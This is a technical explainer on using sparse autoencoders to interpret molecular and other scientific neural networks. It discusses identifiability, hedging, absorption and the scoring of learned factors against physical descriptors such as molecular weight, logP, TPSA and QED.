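# Sparse autoencoders on non-language models: do learned factors follow physical properties?

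## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does it do to a model's internal numbers?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of another, usually much larger, network. It rewrites each list of internal numbers as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each vector, or factor, stands for one recognisable thing, so that a person can read off what the larger network represents. Most of this work concerns language models, where the recognisable thing is a topic or a pattern in text, and somebody has to judge whether a label fits. In a model of molecules, fluids or weather, it can be a measurable quantity, such as a molecule's weight or the strength of a vortex, and researchers can calculate how closely the factor follows it. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a factor may follow a molecule's weight either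 because the network learned to use weight or because any network that adds up atoms, trained or not, also encodes their total weight.

### Embeddings, and how a graph network makes them

A neural network turns its input into numbers and transforms those numbers layer by layer. The list of numbers that represents an input at one layer is its *embedding*. An embedding with $d$ entries is a point in $d$-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Most of what follows is about the directions of these arrows.

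For molecules the usual choice is a graph neural network, which treats atoms as points and bonds as links. Each atom $v$ starts with a vector $h_v$ that records its element and a few other facts. The network then runs several rounds of *message passing*, which Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, wrote in a form general enough to cover at least eight earlier models:

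$$h_v \;\leftarrow\; U\Big(h_v,\; \sum_{u \sim v} M(h_v, h_u, b_{uv})\Big).$$

The sum runs over every atom $u$ bonded to $v$, $b_{uv}$ describes the bond, and $M$ and $U$ are learned functions that may differ from round to round. For each atom, the network computes a message from every neighbour, adds up the messages, and uses the sum to update the atom's vector. Ethanol without its hydrogens is a chain of carbon, carbon, oxygen. After one round, the end carbon's vector depends on the middle carbon, and after two rounds it also depends on the oxygen. After $k$ rounds, an atom's vector depends on everything within $k$ bonds.

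This leaves one vector per atom, and molecules differ in how many atoms they have. *Pooling* (or readout) merges the atom vectors into a single vector for the molecule. The result must not depend on the order of the atoms in the file, and the simplest operation that meets this requirement is a sum, $h = \sum_v h_v$. Averaging also works. A sum over forty atoms tends to be a longer vector than a sum over nine, so sum pooling puts some information about molecule size into the embedding even before training.

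A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied SynFlowNet, a network that builds candidate drug molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and documented reactions. They took the embedding after the last layer and pooled it over atoms, which gave 256 numbers for each of 32,054 molecules. Nobody designed any of these numbers to have a particular meaning.

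### Why the single numbers are hard to read

It is often hard to interpret an embedding by checking which inputs make each of its entries (*neurons*, in many papers) large, because a single entry can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

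Part of the difficulty is that single entries of an embedding need not correspond to concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that if you multiply the embedding by an invertible matrix $M$ and apply $M^{-1}$ before the next weights, the network computes exactly what it did before, even though this can change every entry of the embedding. Concepts have a reason to line up with single entries only where the architecture handles entries one at a time, for instance where it sets negative entries to zero (ReLU).

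A network may also represent more concepts than its embedding has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five concepts in two dimensions and varied how often each concept occurred. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, so the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of its neighbours. This interference is a smaller problem if concepts seldom occur together. High-dimensional embeddings can also hold many concepts with little interference, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$.

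Superposition clearly happens in toy networks, but it is less settled how much it explains why neurons in real networks respond to unrelated inputs, and Elhage and colleagues are cautious about this. Bricken and colleagues also found a second cause, which doesn't require a network to have more features than neurons. For example, suppose an on/off neuron receives one of four mutually exclusive inputs, each calling for a different prediction. If the neuron fires for only one input, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours a neuron that responds to two inputs. This result depends on cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories, and doesn't necessarily hold under squared error. Many physical simulators and property predictors train on squared error, so their neurons may not mix inputs in the same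 way, or to the same degree, as those of a language model.

### The autoencoder, step by step

Suppose that concepts are directions and that only a few are present in any one input. An embedding is then roughly a weighted sum of a few directions. Finding those directions is called sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE does it approximately, with relatively little compute.

The *encoder* takes an embedding $x$ with $d$ entries and computes a code $z$ with $m$ entries:

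$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big).$$

$W_e$ is an $m \times d$ matrix of learned weights, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. The ReLU keeps the code non-negative, so a factor is either absent or present to some degree, and it never counts as "minus three". The *decoder* then rebuilds the embedding:

$$\hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d = b_d + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j ,$$

where $d_j$, the $j$-th column of $W_d$, is the direction that factor $j$ adds when it is active. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small over many embeddings, while the larger network stays frozen. No labels enter anywhere. An SAE on molecular embeddings receives no weights or polarities, and this is why a later match with one of them is interesting at all.

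Good reconstruction alone does not make the factors useful. With twice as many factors as dimensions, an SAE could copy the embedding by using one factor for the positive part of each entry and another for the negative part. Requiring most of $z$ to be zero prevents this.

A small example shows the trade. Let the embedding have two dimensions and the dictionary three directions,

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.6, 0.8),$$

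with all offsets zero and encoder rows equal to the decoder columns, an arrangement that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also used. Feed in $x = (1.3, 1.6)$. The encoder multiplies $x$ by each direction and gets 1.3, 1.6 and 2.06. Keep only the largest, so that the code is $z = (0, 0, 2.06)$. The decoder returns $2.06 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.236, 1.648)$, and the squared error is $0.064^2 + 0.048^2 = 0.0064$, about 0.15% of the squared length of $x$. Using the second direction alone would have left an error of 1.69. Using the first and second together would have rebuilt $x$ perfectly, at the cost of two active entries where one nearly does the job.

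### Three ways to force sparsity

The older method adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the code's entries (the L1 norm):

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

In the example, the perfect two-factor description has a loss of $2.9\lambda$, and the one-factor description has a loss of $0.0064 + 2.06\lambda$. The one-factor description has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.008. But the penalty also shrinks the remaining entries. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the best value for the third factor is 1.86 instead of 2.06, and the error rises from 0.0064 to 0.0464. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, count this shrinkage among the main defects of L1. A roughly constant offset does little harm if the goal is only to correlate a factor with a physical quantity, though weak activations disappear altogether.

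The L1 penalty can also be reduced without making the code any sparser, by lengthening the decoder columns and shrinking the code entries. If the third direction could grow from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(6, 8)$, a code entry of 0.206 would give the same reconstruction with a tenth of the penalty. The standard remedy is to hold every decoder column at length one.

*TopK* drops the penalty and does what the worked example did. It keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

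$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 .$$

The experimenter sets the number of active factors, $k$, directly, whereas the L1 method requires searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it. The drawback is that every input gets the same number of active factors, whether it is simple or complicated.

*BatchTopK*, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, loosens this by applying the limit to a whole batch. For a batch of $B$ inputs with pre-cut values $a_{ij}$,

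$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij} & \text{if } a_{ij} \ge \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is the $(B \times k)$-th largest value in the batch. Say $k = 2$ and two molecules have values (5, 4, 3, 0.1) and (2, 0.5, 0.3, 0). TopK keeps 5 and 4 for one molecule, 2 and 0.5 for the other. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so one molecule gets three factors and the other gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces $\tau$, so that the code for a molecule no longer depends on which others share its batch. On the language model GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues saw some inputs activate a single factor and others more than 80, with better reconstruction than TopK at the same average. They did not test whether people find the factors any easier to understand.

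BatchTopK compares raw values across inputs, so inputs whose embeddings have larger magnitudes will tend to have more active factors. If the embedding is a sum over atoms, those inputs are the large molecules, and the number of active factors could then follow molecular size. Rescaling every embedding to the same magnitude first, as Gao and colleagues did for their language models, should remove most of this effect.

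### Dictionary size and dead factors

The ratio $m/d$ is the *expansion factor*. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries from 512 factors (1×) to 131,072 (256×), and did most of their detailed analysis at 8×. A dictionary with more factors than the embedding has dimensions is overcomplete, and one with fewer is undercomplete. When superposition packs more concepts into the embedding than it has dimensions, only an overcomplete dictionary can give each concept its own direction.

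A S and colleagues trained an overcomplete and an undercomplete SAE on SynFlowNet's 256 numbers. The overcomplete SAE has 1,024 factors and uses BatchTopK with $k = 64$. The undercomplete one has 128 factors and an L1 penalty, and they treat it as compression, useful for finding broad trends but not for making claims about single factors. Its decoder also contains an extra layer with a ReLU, so a factor has no fixed direction, and what it adds to the reconstruction depends on which other factors are active.

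Bigger and sparser is not automatically better. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could assign a direction to every possible embedding and reconstruct everything perfectly, while revealing no structure. At the other end, reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches $d$. Sixty-four active factors for a 256-number embedding is a fairly generous allowance by that standard. (Whether sparsity favours the *true* factors, where there are any, is a question for the next section.)

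Large dictionaries also tend to accumulate *dead factors*, which stop activating for any input during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of factors die when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million factors by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead factors to help reduce the leftover error. Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which resets a dead factor's encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE rebuilds badly.

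Dead factors are a particular problem in science, where data are scarce. A S and colleagues had about 32,000 embeddings to train on, compared with 8 billion for Bricken and colleagues. When they tried BatchTopK with $k$ of 8 or 16, between 85% and 97% of the factors died. The L1 penalties they tried left more than 500 factors active at once, which is too many to be sparse. They settled on $k = 64$ with regular resampling, and 0.64% of factors died. They chose 64 because it trained well on that dataset, so it is not an estimate of how many chemical concepts a molecule contains.

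### From vision research to scientific models

The idea is older than its use on neural networks. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, asked why cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to small patches of a particular orientation and scale. They found that a code which describes natural images with few active elements ends up with elements of much the same kind. So one of the method's early successes was a match between learned directions and something physiologists had measured. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the rule of keeping only the $k$ largest entries to improve image classification.

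Interpreting language models became the main use of sparse autoencoders in 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues published papers on it within weeks of each other. Using an automated score, Cunningham and colleagues found that their directions were easier to label than those from standard methods such as principal component analysis, although the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. In 2024 Gao and colleagues scaled TopK up to GPT-4, and BatchTopK followed that December. From 2024 on, researchers also applied sparse autoencoders to scientific models. *VFUSE* (2026), for example, applies BatchTopK to proteins to search for factors that mark virulence.

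### The descriptors that molecular factors have to match

Studies of molecular models mostly compare factors with *descriptors*, numbers that a fixed rule computes from a molecule's structure. Four of them matter here.

*Molecular weight* is the sum of the masses of the atoms, and serves as a measure of size.

*LogP* measures lipophilicity, or how much more readily a substance dissolves in oil than in water. It is the logarithm of the substance's concentration in octanol divided by its concentration in water when the two liquids are in contact. Software normally estimates it. The common Wildman–Crippen method, as Durrant Lab describes it, sorts atoms into 68 types by their immediate surroundings and adds up the fixed contribution of each atom's type.

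*TPSA*, the topological polar surface area, measures a molecule's polarity by estimating how much of its surface belongs to polar atoms, mainly oxygen and nitrogen with their attached hydrogens. Ertl, Rohde and Selzer, in *Fast Calculation of Molecular Polar Surface Area Directly from SMILES*, fitted contributions for 43 polar fragments to the three-dimensional polar surface areas of 34,810 drug-like molecules. The sum of a molecule's fragment contributions has a correlation of 0.991 with the three-dimensional value, and calculating it requires only the list of atoms and bonds.

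Molecular weight, logP and TPSA are all sums over atoms or small fragments, where each term depends on an atom and its near surroundings. A sum-pooled embedding from a graph network also adds up vectors that each depend on an atom and its near surroundings. A match with any of these descriptors is therefore about the easiest kind for such a network to produce, and an untrained network may well produce one too.

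*QED*, the quantitative estimate of drug-likeness, is built differently. Bickerton, Paolini and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying the chemical beauty of drugs*, took 771 approved oral drugs and looked at how eight properties are distributed among them: molecular weight, logP, polar surface area, hydrogen-bond donors, hydrogen-bond acceptors, rotatable bonds, aromatic rings, and structural alerts (fragments that chemists regard as trouble). For each property they fitted a desirability curve $d_i$ that is high where drugs are common and low where they are rare. QED is the weighted geometric mean of the eight values,

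$$\mathrm{QED} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \ln d_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right),$$

and runs from 0 to 1. The curve for weight rises and then falls, since a molecule can be too light as well as too heavy, and no straight-line function of weight can do that. The geometric mean adds a further nonlinearity, because one very poor property pulls down the whole score however good the others are.

The weights are also very unequal. In the commonly used set, the default in the chemistry software RDKit, structural alerts have weight 0.95, molecular weight 0.66 and polar surface area (TPSA) only 0.06. If a molecule is ideal in every respect except that its molecular weight has a desirability of 0.2, its QED is about 0.76 instead of 1. If its TPSA is the one property with a desirability of 0.2, its QED is about 0.98. A factor that follows TPSA closely may therefore have very little to do with drug-likeness,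 even in a network whose training rewarded only drug-likeness.

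## Why would a learned factor coincide with a physical quantity?

An SAE trains without labels, so a factor can follow molecular weight only if the network stores molecular weight in a form that a single factor can capture. SAE training must also arrive at that form rather than one of the many others that would reconstruct the embedding equally well.

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the usual assumption about how a network stores concepts. It holds that the network assigns each concept a direction in embedding space, and that the distance along this direction gives the amount of the concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, which covers some concepts, from a strong version, which covers all of them and has known counterexamples. The weak version is enough here if it covers the physical quantity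 in question.

Molecular weight is a good candidate for a learned factor because, if the atoms' vectors encode mass along one direction, sum pooling gives total weight along the same direction. QED is a poorer candidate because it multiplies eight desirabilities together, and a network might represent only the eight separate values until its last layers. Some evidence from language models suggests that a plain sum of factors doesn't fully capture a model's activations. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) added terms for combinations of factors to an SAE and cut the reconstruction error by 41%. However, in an earlier version that trained the SAE and the added component separately, about 95% of the component's correction came from linear terms.

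### Reconstruction leaves the axes free

Suppose an SAE has found a code in which one entry is size and another is polarity. Let $R$ be any rotation of the code. Then

$$W_d\, z = (W_d R^\top)(R z),$$

because $R^\top R$ is the identity. The rotated code, with directions rotated to match, rebuilds every embedding exactly as before. After a 45-degree turn, each of the two entries is an equal mixture of size and polarity, and the reconstruction loss has not changed at all.

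Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a more general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Any set of independent continuous quantities that generates some data can be turned into new quantities, each depending on all the old ones, in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the data. A method that uses only the data therefore cannot distinguish the old quantities from the new ones. In the simplest case, two independent bell-curve variables with equal spread form a round cloud when plotted against each other, and the cloud looks the same after any rotation.

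Under the theorem, a method can still succeed on particular data, but only if it makes an assumption that those data satisfy. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify good models without labels. So a researcher who trains several SAEs and keeps the one that best matches TPSA is using labels to choose the model.

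### Sparsity breaks the tie

An SAE is built on the assumption that few concepts are present at once. An example with two concepts shows how this selects axes. The concepts lie on perpendicular axes, each with strength 1 when active, and we compare the L1 penalty of the code on these true axes with its penalty on axes turned by 45 degrees.

| Input | True axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| One concept active | 1 | 1.41 |
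| Both concepts active | 2 | 1.41 |

An input with one active concept lies between the turned axes and needs 0.71 of each. An input with both active lies exactly on one of the turned axes, at distance $\sqrt{2}$. If both are active in a share $p$ of inputs and exactly one in the rest, the average cost is $1 + p$ on the true axes and $\sqrt{2}$ on the turned ones. The true axes win only when

$$p < \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41 .$$

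This calculation allows negative entries in the code. The second concept alone has coordinates 0.71 and −0.71 on the turned axes, and an SAE with a ReLU cannot produce the −0.71. The calculation also limits the dictionary to two directions. A dictionary with room for a third can keep both true axes and add the diagonal between them. The sparsity penalty is then 1 for a single concept and 1.41 for a pair. Its average is $1 + 0.41p$, which is lower than for either two-direction dictionary whenever $p$ is between 0 and 1. The penalty therefore favors an overcomplete SAE that learns a factor for "large and polar" as well as one for "large" and one for "polar".

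*Unique Sharp Local Minimum in $\ell_1$-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) gives a numerical example of the same failure. Each of its two concepts is active with probability 0.67, and when both are active their strengths are nearly equal in size. Both are active in half of the non-zero inputs, which is above the 0.41 threshold, and the true axes do have a higher L1 penalty than the rotated ones.

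The true axes are still a local minimum in that case, and its shape distinguishes it from the competing minimum. The loss rises from it in straight lines, like the sides of a V, whereas the competing minimum has a rounded bottom. Wang and colleagues prove that only the true directions can have a sharp minimum, as long as strengths vary continuously, there is no noise, and there are exactly as many directions as dimensions. They propose a test for sharpness, but ordinary SAE training doesn't include one and can end in the rounded minimum.

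### When the true directions are recoverable

The true directions need not be perpendicular, but the more they overlap, the sparser the code has to be. Wang and colleagues work out the case of $K$ directions in which every pair has the same overlap $\mu$ (the cosine of the angle between them) and $s$ concepts are active at a time. When strengths can be positive or negative, the true directions are a sharp minimum if and only if

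$$\mu\sqrt{s} < \frac{K-s}{K-1}.$$

With 100 directions and 25 active concepts, this requires an overlap below about 0.15. If strengths are never negative, any overlap from 0 up to 1 works in the same case. Many physical quantities, such as masses, areas and counts of atoms, are never negative, which favors the method. LogP is an exception because it can take either sign.

For overcomplete dictionaries, the classical condition uses the *spark*, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent. As *Position* (2025) restates it, an input has a unique description with $k$ active factors if the spark is greater than $2k$. Three different directions in a plane have a spark of 3, so only one-factor descriptions are unique. In a space of 256 dimensions, such as SynFlowNet's, the spark can be as high as 257, so a dictionary can satisfy the condition with 64 active factors.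 The condition applies to exact descriptions with a known dictionary, and doesn't guarantee that training will find the dictionary or the descriptions.

Recent results apply more closely to SAEs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the data can determine the directions even when there are more concepts than dimensions and the number of concepts is unknown. The proof requires that each input contain at most a fixed number of concepts and that there be at least as many inputs as concepts.

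Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when two independently trained SAEs must agree. They first show that agreeing on the dictionary isn't enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can rebuild the data equally well while activating different factors. They then prove that both the dictionary and the codes are nearly fixed under four conditions:

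- reconstruction error is low
- factors that occur in the same input, or in any two inputs taken together, are close to perpendicular
- factors occur in varied enough combinations, so that no two of them always appear together
- the strengths of active factors vary enough within each combination

The third condition could easily fail in chemistry. If every sulfur atom in a dataset belongs to a sulfonamide group, nothing in the data distinguishes a "sulfur" factor from a "sulfonamide" factor. The theorem is also only about agreement between runs, so two SAEs could agree perfectly on a factor that matches no known chemical property. Standard TopK SAEs fell well short of such agreement in the paper's tests.

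Two other results are more discouraging. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE with no offsets and the same weights in encoder and decoder. They find that it generally recovers the true strengths only if concepts are so sparse that inputs almost never contain two. In one of their examples, three concepts have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the network stores the second and third in opposite directions, so they partly cancel before reaching the SAE. The code comes out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the strongest concept appear weaker than the first. A factor affected this way would track its quantity well in some molecules and badly in others, depending on what else they contain.

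Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial 100-dimensional embeddings by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time, then trained four types of SAE on them. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. With a more realistic mix of common and rare directions, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Yet every type explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction did not show that an SAE had found the right directions. This is a hard test, with 32 times as many directions as dimensions, whereas the SynFlowNet SAE has four times as many factors as dimensions. But that SAE also uses BatchTopK, and its low reconstruction error is weak evidence that it found the right directions. If the bias towards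 common directions carries over, a widespread property is more likely to get its own factor than a rare functional group is.

### Quantities that go together

Molecular size and polar surface area tend to rise together, since a larger molecule has room for more oxygen and nitrogen. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what an SAE does with correlated concepts when it has fewer factors than concepts. Their smallest experiment had two perpendicular concepts and one factor. When the concepts occurred independently, the factor matched the first one. When the second occurred only alongside the first, the factor also included about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the two tended not to occur together, the factor included a negative amount of the second.

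The squared error causes this. Say the first concept occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with the second in another 10%. Leaving offsets aside, the best single direction for reconstruction is the leading eigenvector of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which leans about 17 degrees from the first concept towards the second. A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing when the concepts were only weakly correlated, but it didn't help when one implied the other or when they tended to exclude each other.

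When the SAE had one factor for each concept, it recovered both concepts even though they were correlated. Correlation therefore need not make an SAE merge size with polarity, but it probably will in a narrow SAE, which has fewer factors than there are concepts. In SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2b, this kind of merging, called hedging, fell steeply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 factors, though it never reached zero. If a factor in a narrow SAE follows both weight and TPSA, that is only weak evidence that the network itself combines them.

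### Quantities that are never absent

Wang and colleagues point out that the L1 problem becomes ill-conditioned if even one concept is never absent, and weight is such a concept because every molecule has one. Suppose weight has strength 3 and polarity has strength 1, on perpendicular directions, so the L1 penalty is 4. Now suppose the polarity direction turns 45 degrees towards weight. The polarity factor needs a strength of 1.41 to supply the same amount of polarity, and it also supplies 1 unit of weight, which leaves 2 for the weight factor. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty has dropped to 3.41. The turned direction would do worse on inputs that contain polarity and no weight, but there are no such inputs. Any other factor can take over a share of the weight in the same way, so the weight ends up spread over several factors.

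The decoder's offset can hold the average molecular weight, so the code only has to represent departures from the average. These departures can be positive or negative, but a ReLU code can't be negative, so the SAE needs one factor for heavy molecules and an opposite one for light molecules. Nelson and colleagues note that trained SAEs often contain such opposing pairs. Even a perfect "heavy" factor would then be zero for about half of all molecules. If molecular weight followed a bell curve, that factor's correlation with it would be 0.86, even with no error in the SAE or the network.

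A quantity can also follow a curve in embedding space instead of a straight line. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such curves for years, temperatures and colours in the language model Llama 3.1-8B. An SAE could represent a curve with a few factors that span the space it lies in and are active all along it, or it could *tile* the curve, with a separate factor for each stretch. The SAEs they trained on Llama fell in between, with many overlapping factors that each covered part of the range. When the quantity was the year, most SAEs had some factors that represented the decade and others that responded to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years.

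*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that SAEs trained on points from a circle slightly lower their loss by tiling it with more, sparser factors, possibly leaving fewer factors for rarer concepts. If a molecular model stored weight along a curve, an SAE might therefore learn a factor that is active only for molecules between 300 and 350 daltons. The linear correlation between this factor and weight could be close to zero, even though the factor depends only on weight. The SAE would still represent weight across a group of factors, but a search for the single best match would miss this.

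### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries also split concepts that have subtypes. In *feature splitting*, several narrower factors, such as "algebra" and "geometry", replace a broad one, such as "mathematics". This does little harm, because researchers can still recognise the parts and recombine them.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a less visible variant in *A is for Absorption*. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one factor seems to mark words that begin with S, but it is inactive on the word "short". A separate factor for "short" has absorbed it. That factor is active on the word, and its direction contains a small component of "begins with S". When they removed that component, switching off the "short" factor no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

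The arithmetic is the same as for the diagonal direction above. If a general concept and a specific one that implies it each have their own factor, the L1 penalty is 2. A single factor pointing along their sum reduces it to 1.41, and since the specific concept never occurs without the general one, the SAE can reconstruct the input equally well without a separate direction for it. TopK has no L1 penalty, but using one factor instead of two frees an active slot for another factor. *A is for Absorption* reports this effect in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs tested.

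Such hierarchies are common in chemistry. For example, every carboxylic acid contains oxygen, and every pyridine ring is aromatic. A factor for polar oxygen might follow TPSA closely in most molecules but be zero in carboxylic acids, because the acid factor already represents their polarity. A scatter plot of the factor against TPSA would then show a good match except for a row of carboxylic acids at zero. Making the SAE's dictionary smaller reduces absorption but worsens hedging.

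### What counts as a physical feature

All of this assumes that there is an agreed quantity to match. There is one for molecular weight, but fluid dynamics is less settled. Researchers speak of *coherent structures*, roughly patterns of motion that persist for a while as the flow carries them along. They have no single definition of these structures, or even of a vortex.

One common measure is vorticity, the local rate of spin. Consider fluid sliding along a wall in parallel layers, with speed $\gamma y$ at height $y$. Its vorticity has magnitude $\gamma$ everywhere, although nothing swirls. The *Q-criterion* compares rotation with deformation:

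$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\Omega\|^2 - \|S\|^2\right),$$

where $\Omega$ and $S$ are the rotating and deforming parts of the velocity gradient. In the sliding layers the two parts cancel and $Q$ is zero. In fluid that turns like a solid disc at rate $\omega$, $Q$ is $\omega^2$. So the Q-criterion excludes a layer that vorticity would include. It has its own drawbacks: drawing the edge of a vortex requires a threshold, and the value of $Q$ changes for an observer who is rotating. Other definitions follow parcels of fluid over time, and a single snapshot cannot settle whether they hold.

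A factor that is active in shear layers would count as physical if compared with vorticity, but not if compared with the Q-criterion. A match in this field therefore shows agreement with only one formula, and a mismatch with that formula is weak evidence against the factor unless it fails to match the others too.

### Quantities that point somewhere

Weight, logP and TPSA stay the same when a molecule rotates, so they are *invariant*. The force on an atom rotates with the molecule, so it is *equivariant*. A factor's activation is a single number, so it cannot rotate with the molecule as a force does.

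Suppose a network stores the force $F$ on an atom as three entries of its embedding, and a factor reads off the force's component along one fixed direction. The factor's activation is $|F|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the force and that direction. If the force starts out along that direction, rotating it by 90 degrees with the molecule reduces the activation to zero, even though the chemistry is unchanged. Rotating it by 180 degrees makes the value negative, which the ReLU also sets to zero. Covering all orientations takes three signed factors, or six non-negative ones, and none of them follows the force by itself. Some networks avoid this problem by taking only bonds or distances between atoms as input. Their embeddings do not change when the molecule rotates, so a factor can follow the strength of a force but never its direction.

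Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, extend the linear representation hypothesis to rotated inputs. They assume that rotating an input keeps the amount of each concept the same and multiplies the concept directions by a fixed matrix. An ordinary SAE would then need a separate factor for each concept in each orientation. Theirs learns a code that doesn't depend on orientation and a matrix that accounts for the rotation. On artificial data with known concepts, it recovered the concepts better than ordinary SAEs in the harder cases, where there were more concepts than dimensions, even though it reconstructed the embeddings less well. On images of simple shapes, the learned matrix explained more than 97% of the variance in the rotated images' embeddings. These tests used a small number of fixed rotations and flips, whereas a molecule can rotate by any angle about any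 axis, which is a harder problem.

Vectors are easier for factors to follow when the data have fixed axes. In a weather dataset, east is a fixed direction, so the eastward component of the wind is an ordinary signed number. One factor can follow its positive values, when the wind blows from the west, and a second can follow its negative values, when the wind blows from the east.

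## How is a factor matched to a property, and which controls rule out a false match?

A trained SAE's factors have no names. To name them, a researcher runs a set of inputs through the frozen network and the SAE and records how active each factor is on each input. For molecules, this gives a table with a row per molecule and a column per factor. The researcher then computes physical properties of the same molecules, scores every factor against every property, and looks at the molecules that activate the best-scoring factors most. If a factor scores well against TPSA and its top molecules are full of oxygen and nitrogen, the researcher names it the "polarity factor". As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, this naming is "correlational rather than mechanistic", because it is based on when the factor is active and not on what the network does with it.

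### Scoring a factor against a property

The most common score for a continuous property is the Pearson correlation between the factor's activation $z_i$ and the property $y_i$ over all inputs $i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}} .$$

The Pearson correlation reaches 1 only for a straight-line relationship, and a few extreme inputs can dominate it. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it works for any steadily rising relationship and limits the influence of outliers. But a sparse factor is zero on most inputs, and those zeros all tie, which lowers the Spearman correlation. If 64 of 1,024 factors are active on each molecule, the average factor is active on 6.25% of molecules. A factor that is active only on the heaviest 6.25% and ranks them perfectly has a Spearman correlation with weight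 of only 0.42.

For yes-or-no properties, such as whether a molecule contains boron, the usual score is the AUROC. It is the probability that a random input with the property activates the factor more than a random input without it, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(z^+ > z^-) + \tfrac12 P(z^+ = z^-).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. The AUROC does not depend on how common the property is, which makes it misleading for rare properties. In the SynFlowNet data of A S and colleagues, 92 of 32,054 molecules contain boron. A factor that was equally active on all 92 and on 5% of the rest would have an AUROC of 0.975, yet about 1,600 of the 1,690 molecules that activate it would have no boron.

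The F1 score would catch this. It treats the factor as a classifier that answers "yes" above some threshold, and combines precision $P$ (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The imaginary boron factor scores 0.10. But F1 is inflated for common properties. If 90% of molecules have an aromatic ring, a factor that is active on every molecule scores 0.95. F1 also depends on the threshold, which the researcher can choose to raise the score.

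Enrichment looks only at the inputs that activate a factor most. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, define it as

$$E_q = \frac{P(y = 1 \mid z \ge Q_q)}{P(y = 1)},$$

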